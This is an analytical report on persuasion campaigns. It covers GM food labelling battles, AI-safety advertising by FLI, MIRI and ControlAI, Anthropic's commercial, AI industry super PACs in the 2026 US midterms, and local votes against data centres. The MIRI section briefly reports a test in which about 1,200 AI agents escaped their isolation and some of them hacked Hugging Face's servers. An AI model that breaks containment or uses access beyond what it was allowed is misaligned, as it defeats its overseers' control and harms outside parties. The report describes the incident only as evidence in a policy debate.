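Few Americans who wanted labels had thought about them much. In 2013 researchers at Rutgers University asked people what information they would like added to food labels, and only 7% mentioned genetic modification. When asked directly whether GM food should carry a label, 73% said yes. Two years later an Oklahoma State University survey found that about 80% of Americans also favoured compulsory labels on food containing DNA, which nearly all food contains. People tend to agree when a question mentions no cost, so campaigners can learn very little from their answers about how they will vote.

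This kind of support is easy to attack. The companies could persuade voters who wanted labels in principle that this measure was expensive or badly written, without convincing them that GM food was safe. Voters who are unsure tend to choose "no", because it leaves things as they are. Supporters had to defend every exemption in their text, because one lasting doubt was enough for their opponents.

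The advertising probably explains much of why the measures lost, but not the whole fall in the polls. Support for ballot measures often drops as voting day approaches and people learn the details, whoever is advertising. Most of California's large newspapers also opposed Proposition 37. The measures did worst where the spending was most lopsided, which fits de Figueiredo and colleagues' finding that spending against a Californian initiative makes it less likely to pass. But four states with different electorates are too few to separate the effect of the money from everything else. And a cause that wins nearly half the vote despite being outspent by two or even five to one has some real support.

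### Vermont forces a national law

The campaigners did better with legislators. Connecticut and Maine passed labelling laws that would take effect only if enough neighbouring states did the same. In May 2014 Vermont, a state of about 626,000 people, passed a law without that condition, to take effect on 1 July 2016. The food industry sued but failed to have the law suspended.

National companies could not easily print separate packets for one small state. In January 2016 the Campbell Soup Company said it would label its GM products across the country and support a compulsory national standard. General Mills, Mars, Kellogg and ConAgra announced national labels that March. The companies had just spent some $105 million over about two years defeating labeling measures at the polls in four states, but they agreed to label nationwide because of a law that covered 0.2% of the population.

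They had also been asking Congress to block state labelling laws. In 2015 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have done so and left labels voluntary, but it stalled in the Senate in March 2016. The compromise that President Obama signed on 29 July 2016 made disclosure compulsory nationwide, but it also overrode Vermont's law, which had been in force for four weeks. Some proposals in Congress would similarly override state laws on AI.

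The federal rules were weaker than Vermont's. Companies could use a symbol or a scannable code instead of words, and the official term was "bioengineered", which few shoppers knew. Regulators exempted highly refined ingredients, such as sugar and oil, if they contained no detectable modified genetic material. The rules became mandatory only in 2022. In October 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that the exemption for refined foods was unlawful.

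The companies won every one of these ballots and kept their market. More than 90% of American maize and soya is still genetically modified. But the companies had also spent heavily to prevent compulsory disclosure, and the campaigners won a national rule requiring it, though few shoppers notice it. In Europe the campaigners won much more, although farmers there still feed their animals imported GM soya and the resulting meat needs no label.

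### What the labels did to opinion

Many in the industry feared that consumers would see labels on GM food as a warning. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) tested this by comparing 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the country, collected before and after Vermont's labels appeared. Opposition to GM food fell by 19% in Vermont relative to the change elsewhere.

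The likely explanation is that labels give people a sense of control, and people tolerate risks better when they can choose them. This would also help explain why Europeans turned against GM food when unlabelled soya arrived. The study covered only one small state, and something else in Vermont could have changed at the same time, including the end of a long public argument about GM food. But the findings do make it hard to claim that a plain label frightens people. The industry might have gained more acceptance by labelling its food in 1996 than by advertising in 1998.

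### A campaign against a small risk?

The most serious criticism of the campaigners is that they won rules against a danger most scientists thought was small. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that GM crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2015, 88% of scientists in a large American scientific society said GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public.

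In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019), Fernbach, Light and colleagues asked people to rate their own understanding of GM food, then tested their knowledge of science and genetics. In the United States, France and Germany, as opposition became more extreme, test scores fell and people's confidence in their own understanding rose.

However, the Greenpeace briefing *Consumers, Food Producers and Retailers Say “No!” to Genetically Engineered Products* cites European surveys from 1991 to 1996 in which knowledge of the technology and scepticism about it grew together. Both findings can be true, because a whole population can learn more and become warier while its most extreme members remain the worst informed. Neither finding shows that knowledge, or the lack of it, caused the opposition.

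Greenpeace also argued that the dispute was about more than whether the food was safe to eat. It objected that a few companies would control the seed supply, that people had a right to avoid food they thought unnatural, and that nobody could recall a modified plant once it had spread. The environmental worry had some support. In British farm trials published in 2003, fields of GM sugar beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and insects than conventional fields because the weedkiller worked so well, although GM maize fields had more than conventional maize fields. The National Academies found that heavy use of the same weedkillers had produced resistant weeds, a major problem for farmers.

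These replies justify some of what the campaigners won. People can reasonably want to know what is in their food without proof that it is dangerous, and it was reasonable to demand trials before farmers planted a crop across the country. The replies give much weaker support to a general halt to approvals, and they don't justify telling newspaper readers that the food could kill them. The halt also did harm outside Europe. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argues in *Starved for Science* (2008) that European attitudes discouraged African governments from approving GM crops, including ones that might have helped poor farmers. It is hard to say how much those farmers lost, because many of the crops designed for them were still years from working.

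## Advocacy groups' advertisements about AI

Groups that want governments to regulate advanced AI have been buying advertisements since at least 2025. These advertisements are closer to pure paid campaigns than most of the older cases, because the sponsors write the message and pay for the space. The groups disagree about what to warn people of. Some of their advertisements are about jobs, children and human dignity, while others warn that superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks) could kill everyone.

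In June 2025 the Alliance for Secure AI, a new group hoping to unite left and right behind regulation, spent a six-figure sum on advertisements aimed at the Washington area. QOSHE's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) describes two spots with different messages for different audiences. One used a clip of Senator Ted Cruz asking Elon Musk about the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity". Congress was then debating AI regulation as part of a budget bill, so the intended viewers probably included legislators and their staff. A national poll could not have detected an effect on so few people.

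### "Protect What's Human"

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, began a bigger campaign, "Protect What's Human", on 9 February 2026. The campaign could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). North Carolina's share was $1.2 million for television, streaming and online advertisements (Cardinal & Pine, 2026).

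The two advertisements, "Hands" and "Wisdom", show farmers touching wheat, carpenters cutting wood and children reading or riding bikes. In one, the narrator says that "our hands built America" and that tools never replaced the people who held them. That advertisement ends with "Protect what's human, regulate AI." In *'Protect what's human'*, Combs quotes the other advertisement's questions about whether the next generation will still have the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and whether they will be able to think for themselves.

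These advertisements warn that AI will replace people, not that it will kill them, though FLI's own worries go further. FLI had called for a prohibition on superintelligence in an October 2025 statement, and its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, told Cardinal & Pine that AI posed risks to "the human race as a whole" and that only a year or two remained to deal with them.

One advantage of the milder message is that viewers can easily picture losing a job or a child confiding in a chatbot, so in Kim Witte's terms they are more likely to feel susceptible. Another is that the harms have real victims. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, endorsed the campaign. The drawback is that a law on children's chatbots might satisfy many of the people the message worries while companies keep building more powerful AI, much as the test ban satisfied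 people who feared fallout.

The closing text asks for regulation but names no bill. It also doesn't mention Aguirre's minimum demand, which is outside testing before companies release an AI system, as governments require for medicines.

Hardin reports that large majorities in all five states already supported regulating AI. If so, the campaign had little to gain by persuading more people, and its best chance was to make people care more or to show legislators how many of their voters cared. That takes repeated advertising, but even the full $8 million would come to only about 27 cents for each of the five states' roughly 30 million residents. Food and seed companies spent about $3 per resident to defeat GM food labels in Washington state.

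The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has reported what advertising it bought but not what the advertisements achieved. Its *New Poll* (2026) describes a national survey of 1,004 likely voters, taken ten days after the launch, in which more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI. Only about 90 respondents would have lived in the five states where the campaign began, too few to compare with the rest of the country. Because the campaign started in only some states, changes in opinion there after the launch could be compared with changes elsewhere, although FLI may have picked states where opinion was already moving.

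The campaign may also have helped to build a coalition. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) presents the advertisements as the start of a "pro-human movement", followed by a joint declaration and a one-day assembly in Washington that drew more than 650 leaders and advocates. SANE's fallout advertisements also helped to build an organisation, but their coupons linked new supporters to particular advertisements, whereas people may have joined FLI's coalition without seeing any of its advertisements.

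### "Do Not Accept"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) chose the opposite message. For its first two decades it mainly did technical research on how to build superintelligent AI safely, but it has since turned to raising the alarm (MIRI, 2025). *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* described experiments with op-eds, podcasts and interviews, and MIRI hoped to try books, videos and possibly film. MIRI acknowledged there that each channel's effectiveness was hard to measure, so it would try many at once.

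According to *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, MIRI made the film "Do Not Accept" with a partner called Don't Panic, and planned to show it in cinemas and buy outdoor advertising in New York. The film, which came out in November 2026, presents AI companies as having signed the public up to terms that nobody agreed to.

The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, lists terms that visitors "accept". The first three are that AI is already escaping its makers' control, that the companies don't understand how it works, and that they keep breaking their safety promises. The fourth is "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone." The fifth is that the companies can't stop, because someone else might build it first. Visitors can then add their names to a public refusal.

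To support the first term, the site describes a recent test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents created a shared message board, although the company had tried to isolate them from one another and from the internet. About 700 of them took part in hacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and ran code on its servers.

The fourth term is harder to support. The site prominently cites a 2023 statement, signed by leading researchers and the heads of the main AI companies, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People who think extinction is unlikely can still sign that, so it justifies calling the risk serious but not calling extinction very likely.

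According to Witte, a message this frightening needs an equally convincing remedy. Signing is easy, but visitors also have to believe that refusing will make a difference. The site addresses this under its last term with a video on whether humanity could save itself, and cites nuclear treaties and the few companies that control advanced chipmaking. Someone who sees only a poster or the film may never reach this part of the site.

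rcc, who welcomed MIRI's decision to spend money on communication, thought the film would persuade few people who were new to the subject. It doesn't define superintelligence, and neither does the website. It says that superintelligence threatens everything we love but gives no reason why. rcc's main objection is that the film arouses feelings about extinction, which everyone already thinks is bad, and then asks people to stop superintelligence, without connecting the two. Viewers must visit the website to hear the argument, and they have been given little reason to go.

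Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of murderous AI from films such as *The Terminator*. He argued that many people respond better when the emotion comes before the reasons. He also thought that the term "artificial superintelligence" is mostly self-explanatory and makes clear that the film isn't about today's chatbots. rcc answered that most people's picture of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots and jokes about its mistakes, which makes *The Terminator* seem far-fetched.

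Seth Herd defended the campaign on different grounds. He argued any advertising is better than none, because a cause that never advertises looks like one few people care about. He also thought a simple reminder could work, since most well-informed people had heard about the Hugging Face attack. If he is right, the film could raise the salience of AI risk without persuading anyone new.

The criticism about the missing link is the strongest of these points. Viewers already know that extinction would be severe, so the film needs to make it seem possible. If it leaves out the reasons, whether viewers find extinction possible will depend on what they already believe. But rcc and both defenders knew the argument before they saw the film, so they were guessing how someone new to it would react. MIRI could find out with a randomised survey experiment.

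As of early December, there was no published evidence that the film had changed opinion. Its signature count will not show how many signers the film persuaded and how many already agreed. A rise in public concern would also be hard to attribute to the film, because the Hugging Face attack had been in the news since July.

### ControlAI's case for talking only about extinction

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, wants an international ban on developing superintelligence. It has given the most detailed account of how advertising might lead to a law. *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of its website, says that experts consider the extinction risk "on par with nuclear war" and that prohibiting superintelligence would prevent it. Readers can then click a button to act. Fear-appeal researchers recommend presenting a remedy alongside the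 threat in this way.

ControlAI argues that countries that joined a ban would give up economic and military advantages and might have to pressure others that refused, so governments would look for half-measures. It believes they will resist half-measures only if awareness is widespread, so that the demand for a ban doesn't come from one small faction, and if people understand specifically that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

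For this reason, ControlAI thinks that a vague dislike of AI is not enough and can sometimes do harm, because people who merely dislike AI may settle for weak laws that don't address superintelligence. It cites the environmental movement as a warning. It says the movement gathered supporters with many different grievances and ended up opposing nuclear power, which would have helped with climate change. ControlAI once campaigned against deepfakes, but since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction. It would count staff time spent on job losses or autonomous weapons as a failure. By that standard, much of "Protect What's Human" focuses on the wrong issues.

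The older cases support half of this argument. The test ban showed that a partial law can satisfy the public and leave the larger danger in place. But arguments about money, not safety, saved California's nuclear law in court and probably helped Missouri's measure pass. Campaigners who talk only about the worst outcome may attract supporters who have the right aim, but too few to pass anything.

ControlAI estimates that a budget of about $50 million a year would give it roughly a 10% chance of achieving a ban on superintelligence, and $500 million about 30%. It says these probabilities are mostly gut feeling and that the lower budget could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million. Success would also require superintelligence to become one of the ten most important issues to the public in the United States and two or three other major countries. The United States and China would then have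 to join the ban, or the countries that did join would have to be strong enough to deter the rest.

The group expects no powerful opposition because almost nobody wants to die, so it thinks it can succeed with far less money than campaigns on abortion or marijuana. This is the weakest part of the plan, since a company can fight a ban without favouring extinction. It only has to argue that extinction is unlikely, or that the ban would hand the technology to a rival country.

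### What the advertising would do

About $16 million of the $50 million would buy advertising space. ControlAI prices the space at YouTube rates, which average about $9 per thousand views but range from $3 to $23. At those rates, $16 million would buy between 700 million and 5.3 billion views. The group estimates its reach in the United States so far at about 200 million, including unpaid views.

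ControlAI follows a marketing rule of thumb that people need to see a message seven to ten times to remember it. It cautiously estimates 800 million American views, which would reach each adult only about three times if spread evenly. ControlAI would therefore concentrate the campaign on perhaps a tenth of adults, reaching each about 30 times. That is more often than the "Tips" advertisements reached the average person in three months, but "Tips" had a larger budget and promoted an action that directly benefited the viewer.

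The advertisements would aim first to be remembered, and then to recruit people to email or telephone their legislators. ControlAI had about 180,000 email subscribers when it drew up the plan, and hoped to reach 2 million supporters within a year. Around 2% of its subscribers respond to a typical request. At that rate, 2 million supporters would produce about 40,000 responses, or some 90 per House district. A legislator could easily overlook 90 messages, which is why ControlAI would focus on a few states.

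The plan also includes paying some online video makers. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, lists 14 videos made with creators who have a combined total of more than 20 million subscribers, though subscribers don't watch every video. Other groups are doing the same. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a gathering in Berkeley, California, where people who usually made videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on warning their audiences about rogue AI. Viewers may trust a familiar presenter more than a commercial, but subscriber counts don't show whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

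### Lawmakers persuaded in person

ControlAI's most impressive results come from Britain. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed its statement, 93 of them in the UK Parliament and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The group had started in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts, and about three people worked on the campaign. lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and judged it among the fastest. They belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest.

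We can learn little about advertising from the signatures, because ControlAI collected them mainly by meeting politicians. It held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. Some others signed by email or before their meeting began, so they may have needed little persuading. Politicians who agree to a meeting are also likely to be more sympathetic than those who decline.

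Emails from the public, which advertising is supposed to generate, accounted for very few signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza and a co-author estimate that these alone produced about five to ten signatures, or at most one per 1,000 emails. The emails may also have made other politicians more willing to accept a meeting, which the estimate would miss. Andrea reports that some 30,000 people across Britain and the United States sent more than 160,000 messages, or about five each.

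One of the eight comparisons suggests that public pressure can do more. Starting in 2005, Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" campaign got around 200,000 people to write to their members of Parliament (MPs). It collected signatures from 412 MPs, and in 2008 Britain passed the world's first binding national climate law. Most politicians already accepted that climate change was real, whereas few had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI began. Still, the Big Ask had the clearest effect on the law of the British campaigns, and it relied on far more letters than ControlAI has generated.

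Supporters of the British statement also ask for less than ControlAI wants. They recognise extinction risk and call superintelligence a threat to national and global security, but they ask for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, not a ban. Since the campaign began, the House of Lords has debated the subject twice. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but the House of Commons had not considered it by early May. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still put the number of the statement's supporters at "more than 125" at the end of July.

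### The companies' own advertising

AI companies spent $383 million on television advertisements in 2025, nearly 50 times the most that FLI said it might spend. Tech Brew's *Fortune favors the lobbyists* (2026) describes this, along with the $125 million raised for the 2026 midterm elections, as an effort to shape public opinion and weaken regulation. Some of the television advertising must also have been meant to sell products. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that Build American AI, a new industry-backed group, was preparing a multimillion-dollar series of issue advertisements in favour of federal rules instead of state ones. This was a more direct response to the advocates, and the kind of organised opposition that ControlAI had hoped the subject would not attract.

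Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has used fear of AI in its own commercial. It announced the campaign on 9 July 2026 with a list of questions, including whether AI makes the world more dangerous, and said in *Inviting hard questions* (2026) that its job is to address them. The commercial ran during a World Cup quarter-final that weekend. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, describes a burning house, then what looks like surveillance footage of a crowd. A voice asks, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", and the picture cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The mood then lifts, and the tagline is "There's hope in hard questions".

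The images would suit MIRI's film, but MIRI asks viewers to refuse, while Anthropic invites them to trust a company that takes the danger seriously. A viewer might conclude that the danger is real, since even a company building AI admits it, and this would help campaigners for regulation. It would hurt those campaigners if the viewer concluded instead that someone responsible is already dealing with the danger.

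Reactions to the commercial were divided. The headline of Nield (2026), *Either 'profoundly beautiful' or 'dystopian marketing slop'*, gives both extremes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had thought the commercial was satire. Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions* argued that Anthropic's picture of itself as the good guy clashed with how the public saw AI. Landymore took a similar view. Some critics go further and say that talk of danger is itself a way to sell AI.

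None of this measures how the commercial affected its audience. Altman runs a competitor, and people who post about an advertisement are a small, unrepresentative share of those who see it. Critics were also sure that Monsanto's 1998 advertisements had backfired, but the polls weren't enough to confirm it.

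## Advertising about AI in the 2026 US elections

AI companies and their investors also paid for advertising in the 2026 midterms through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The advertisements were for or against candidates rather than laws, and many didn't mention AI.

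### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. Its main donors are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, along with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, puts their combined contributions at $125 million.

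Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending that money on elections. But Public First Action has passed about $24 million to the network's super PACs, and because it doesn't have to name its donors, outsiders can't tell whose money paid for the advertisements.

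Each network has one super PAC for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans, so both can claim friends in whichever party wins.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He ran in the Democratic primary for a US House seat in Manhattan, and in November 2025 Leading the Future promised to stop him. The two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, about 42% of their primary spending.

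Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against him. Super PACs supporting him spent a total of $19 million, according to Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Estimates of Public First's share range from $12 million to $15 million, and some of the rest came from Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and investor in Anthropic.

Some attack advertisements were about Bores's earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that he had quit over concerns about that work. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded Palantir. Leading the Future told reporters that it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead.

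On 23 June Bores finished second in a field of five. Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote. Neither AI network had backed Lasher, but Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, had contributed $10 million to support him, and observers had expected him to win. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety too. In his victory speech he told the AI companies that he would not take his cues "from either of you".

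Leading the Future had therefore defeated Bores without getting a friendlier member of Congress. Lasher also wanted a moratorium on building data centres, which Bores did not. Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had just hired to lead its work on long-term strategy, suggested afterwards that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores. The result wasn't a success for Public First either, since its side lost despite outspending the opposition by more than two to one.

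Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, thinks the attacks helped Bores. He says in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future entered the race, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning. If he is right, the attacks had a boomerang effect. But $19 million of supportive advertising and a lot of news coverage also reached the same voters, and together these could have raised a little-known candidate's polling without the attacks.

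The networks may have cared more about influencing other candidates than about this seat. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks technology companies' political spending, said before the vote that one junior member would have little influence on AI law and that a major aim of the super PACs was to send a message to other candidates (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

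It is unclear which message those candidates received. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because his side had shown it could raise enough money to defend an ally. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, dismissed this as spin. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* provides the best evidence that the threat had weakened, citing an anonymous source familiar with Leading the Future's strategy who said the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in this way. Even so, a legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it could bring $8 million of advertising against her.

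### Advertisements that left out AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video advertising campaigns for and against congressional candidates, and found that the networks' advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate for having "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican arm called Chris Gober, a Texas candidate, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's arms also adjusted their view of President Trump to suit the voters they addressed.

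The advertisement for Gober came closest to the subject of AI by mentioning technology investment in Texas that would "defeat China", according to the Texas Tribune (2026). In Illinois, AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent millions on the March primaries, but their advertisements and leaflets only occasionally alluded to either industry, according to Fortune (2026).

Super PAC names such as Think Big, American Mission, and Jobs and Democracy didn't mention AI either. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, says that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

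An advertisement that doesn't mention AI can't change what viewers think about AI. It can help elect a candidate who knows who paid for the advertisement, which may be enough for a donor who wants a hearing in Congress. But if the candidate wins, neither network can say that voters endorsed its policy.

An industry with an unpopular product has an obvious reason to avoid naming it. Public First's silence about AI is more surprising, because polls suggested that most voters shared its worries. It probably avoided the subject because voters cared more about other issues. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, in which AI had risen faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. A super PAC that just wants its candidate to win will talk about something nearer the top of the list.

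### The general election

Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive November race. Darline Graham, a Republican, had taken over the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. In an August debate she said the country needed to build data centres. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website under that name.

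AI super PACs spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million supporting Graham, depending on the count, and her opponents used the spending to argue against her. A group that backs Democratic Senate candidates ran an advertisement saying that "now data centers are bankrolling her campaign" (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). A poll in the last week showed both candidates at 48%, and Andrews won.

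The nickname may have helped, but Democrats did well in other Republican states that night. They also took a Senate seat in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000. The table covers the competitive races that drew more than $500,000 of AI money and for which *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) had a result the next morning. Guardrails Alliance is a group of technology workers and activists who want stronger regulation, and Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that promotes AI. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, focuses mainly on AI regulation and is on the same side as Public First.

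| Race | Main AI spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, at least $4 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $1 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for the Republican in his primary | Democrat |
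| Colorado 8th district | You Can Push Back, $977,000 for the Democrat in his primary; Public First, $600,000 against the Republican | Democrat |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for the Republican in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in November | Democrat |

Democrats won all six races in the table, regardless of which side the spending supported. Public First's win in Colorado and loss in Alabama are therefore little evidence of whether its advertising worked, and a national swing to the Democrats is a simpler explanation for all six results.

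The networks' records in the primaries looked much better. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won, and Public First had lost only one of its 11 races, Bores's. But both mostly supported candidates who were likely to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this inflates a success rate, using the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI industry used as a model for its own. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

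After the primaries, the AI networks shifted mostly to safe seats. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election and had just over $20 million left at the end. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group critical of corporate money in politics, told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

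### Forty of 41 votes against data centres

On the same day, voters decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. They sided against the data centres in 40, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Ohio held 21 of the votes. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it.

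Many of the margins were wide. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) names five Ohio towns where restrictions passed with about 70% of the vote or more. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan volunteer movement, supported charter amendments in ten towns, and all ten passed.

By contrast, voters rejected Proposition 15 and GM labels. The difference may be that in those contests the industry could warn voters that regulation would raise their electricity or grocery bills. This time the technology's opponents could warn about bills, because people blamed data centres for higher electricity prices. Voters could also picture a particular site, and didn't have to judge a disputed claim about what AI might do one day.

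The 40 wins overstate how the whole country would vote. Measures reach the ballot in places where people have already organised, so these towns were probably more hostile than average. Still, 76% of respondents in an NBC News exit poll opposed building a new data centre where they live.

In the same poll, 56% rated AI and data centres as at least a major factor in their choice of candidate for Congress. That is hard to reconcile with the issue's rank of 29th out of 39 a few months earlier. Concern probably grew, but the questions also differed. People ranking 39 issues can move one up only by moving others down, while people asked about a single issue in an exit poll can call it important without comparing it with anything else.

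### Is AI becoming a party issue?

The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, searched television, radio and online advertisements from July to October for messages against the industry. Its report, *The AI Election* (2026), counted 125 Democratic campaigns for Congress or governor that used such messages and 28 Republican ones. Both parties used them in 17 races. The report cites estimates that campaigns spent $60 million on these advertisements. According to the report, Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024.

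Despite its title, the count could include advertisements that did not mention AI, because the search terms included "surveillance", "online safety" and "big tech". A campaign that ran one qualifying advertisement counted the same as a campaign that ran almost nothing else. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption. For example, Mary Peltola, a Senate candidate in Alaska, blamed data centres for rising bills. Some candidates warned about the dangers of AI itself, but this was less common.

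The group also has a stake in the answer. It urges Democrats to stop courting Silicon Valley donors and refers to a Democratic win as "our victory". It argues that the message must work because so many campaigns tested it before paying to broadcast it. But those tests show what campaigns expected to work, and campaigns also copy one another. The message appeared in nearly all the closest races, but candidates in close races advertise more about everything.

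Spending on candidates supports the same conclusion. Rouhandeh reports that by late October, groups promoting AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, while groups sceptical of it had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. Newsweek rated members of Congress on data centres from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster); Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. President Trump had tied his economic programme to the AI industry, which made the industry an obvious target for Democrats, who were out of power.

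Voters seem less divided than their representatives. Restrictions passed easily in Ohio towns with many Republican voters, and some Republican politicians took similar positions. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who had welcomed data centres as lieutenant governor, sponsored legislation to stop them from raising household bills. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won his June race for the state Senate after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

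Data centres were becoming a party issue in Congress by 2026, but there is less sign of a partisan split over the safety of AI models. Surveys and experiments on partisan division can test for such a split more directly than campaign advertisements can.

### What local anger did without advertising

Opposition to data centres was growing well before the midterm advertisements. In 2025, anger about electricity bills helped Democrats win two seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's utilities. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes a fight over costs and pollution that Black environmental organisers had waged for years. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans resented tax breaks for data centres while their schools were closing.

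Candidates then bought advertisements about a grievance that voters already had. This could have made voters care more about the issue and influenced whom they blamed, but it didn't create the anger. The industry's advertising didn't calm that anger, although Build American AI, the issue-advertising group linked to Leading the Future, spent at least $2.54 million on television, with Ohio as its main target.

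The effect of worry about jobs is harder to trace, since no town voted on automation. Sledge lists job worries alongside data centres as a cause of public hostility to AI. Voters were also concerned about prices, corruption and immigration enforcement. Nobody has compared similar districts with and without these advertisements, so the number of votes they changed is unknown. Earlier experiments on election advertising suggest the number is small.

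### The law by December 2026

Fear of losing led some politicians to change policy before the vote. On 21 September Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centres. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, who was campaigning for a moratorium, still won. Californian legislators had reacted similarly to Proposition 15 in 1976, passing a milder law before they knew the result.

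Hinojosa's moratorium would last until the state legislature passes rules on water, electricity, air and property rights, and the session that could pass them ends in mid-2027. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for a pause. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. Until those states act, the towns' votes are the election's most concrete legal result.

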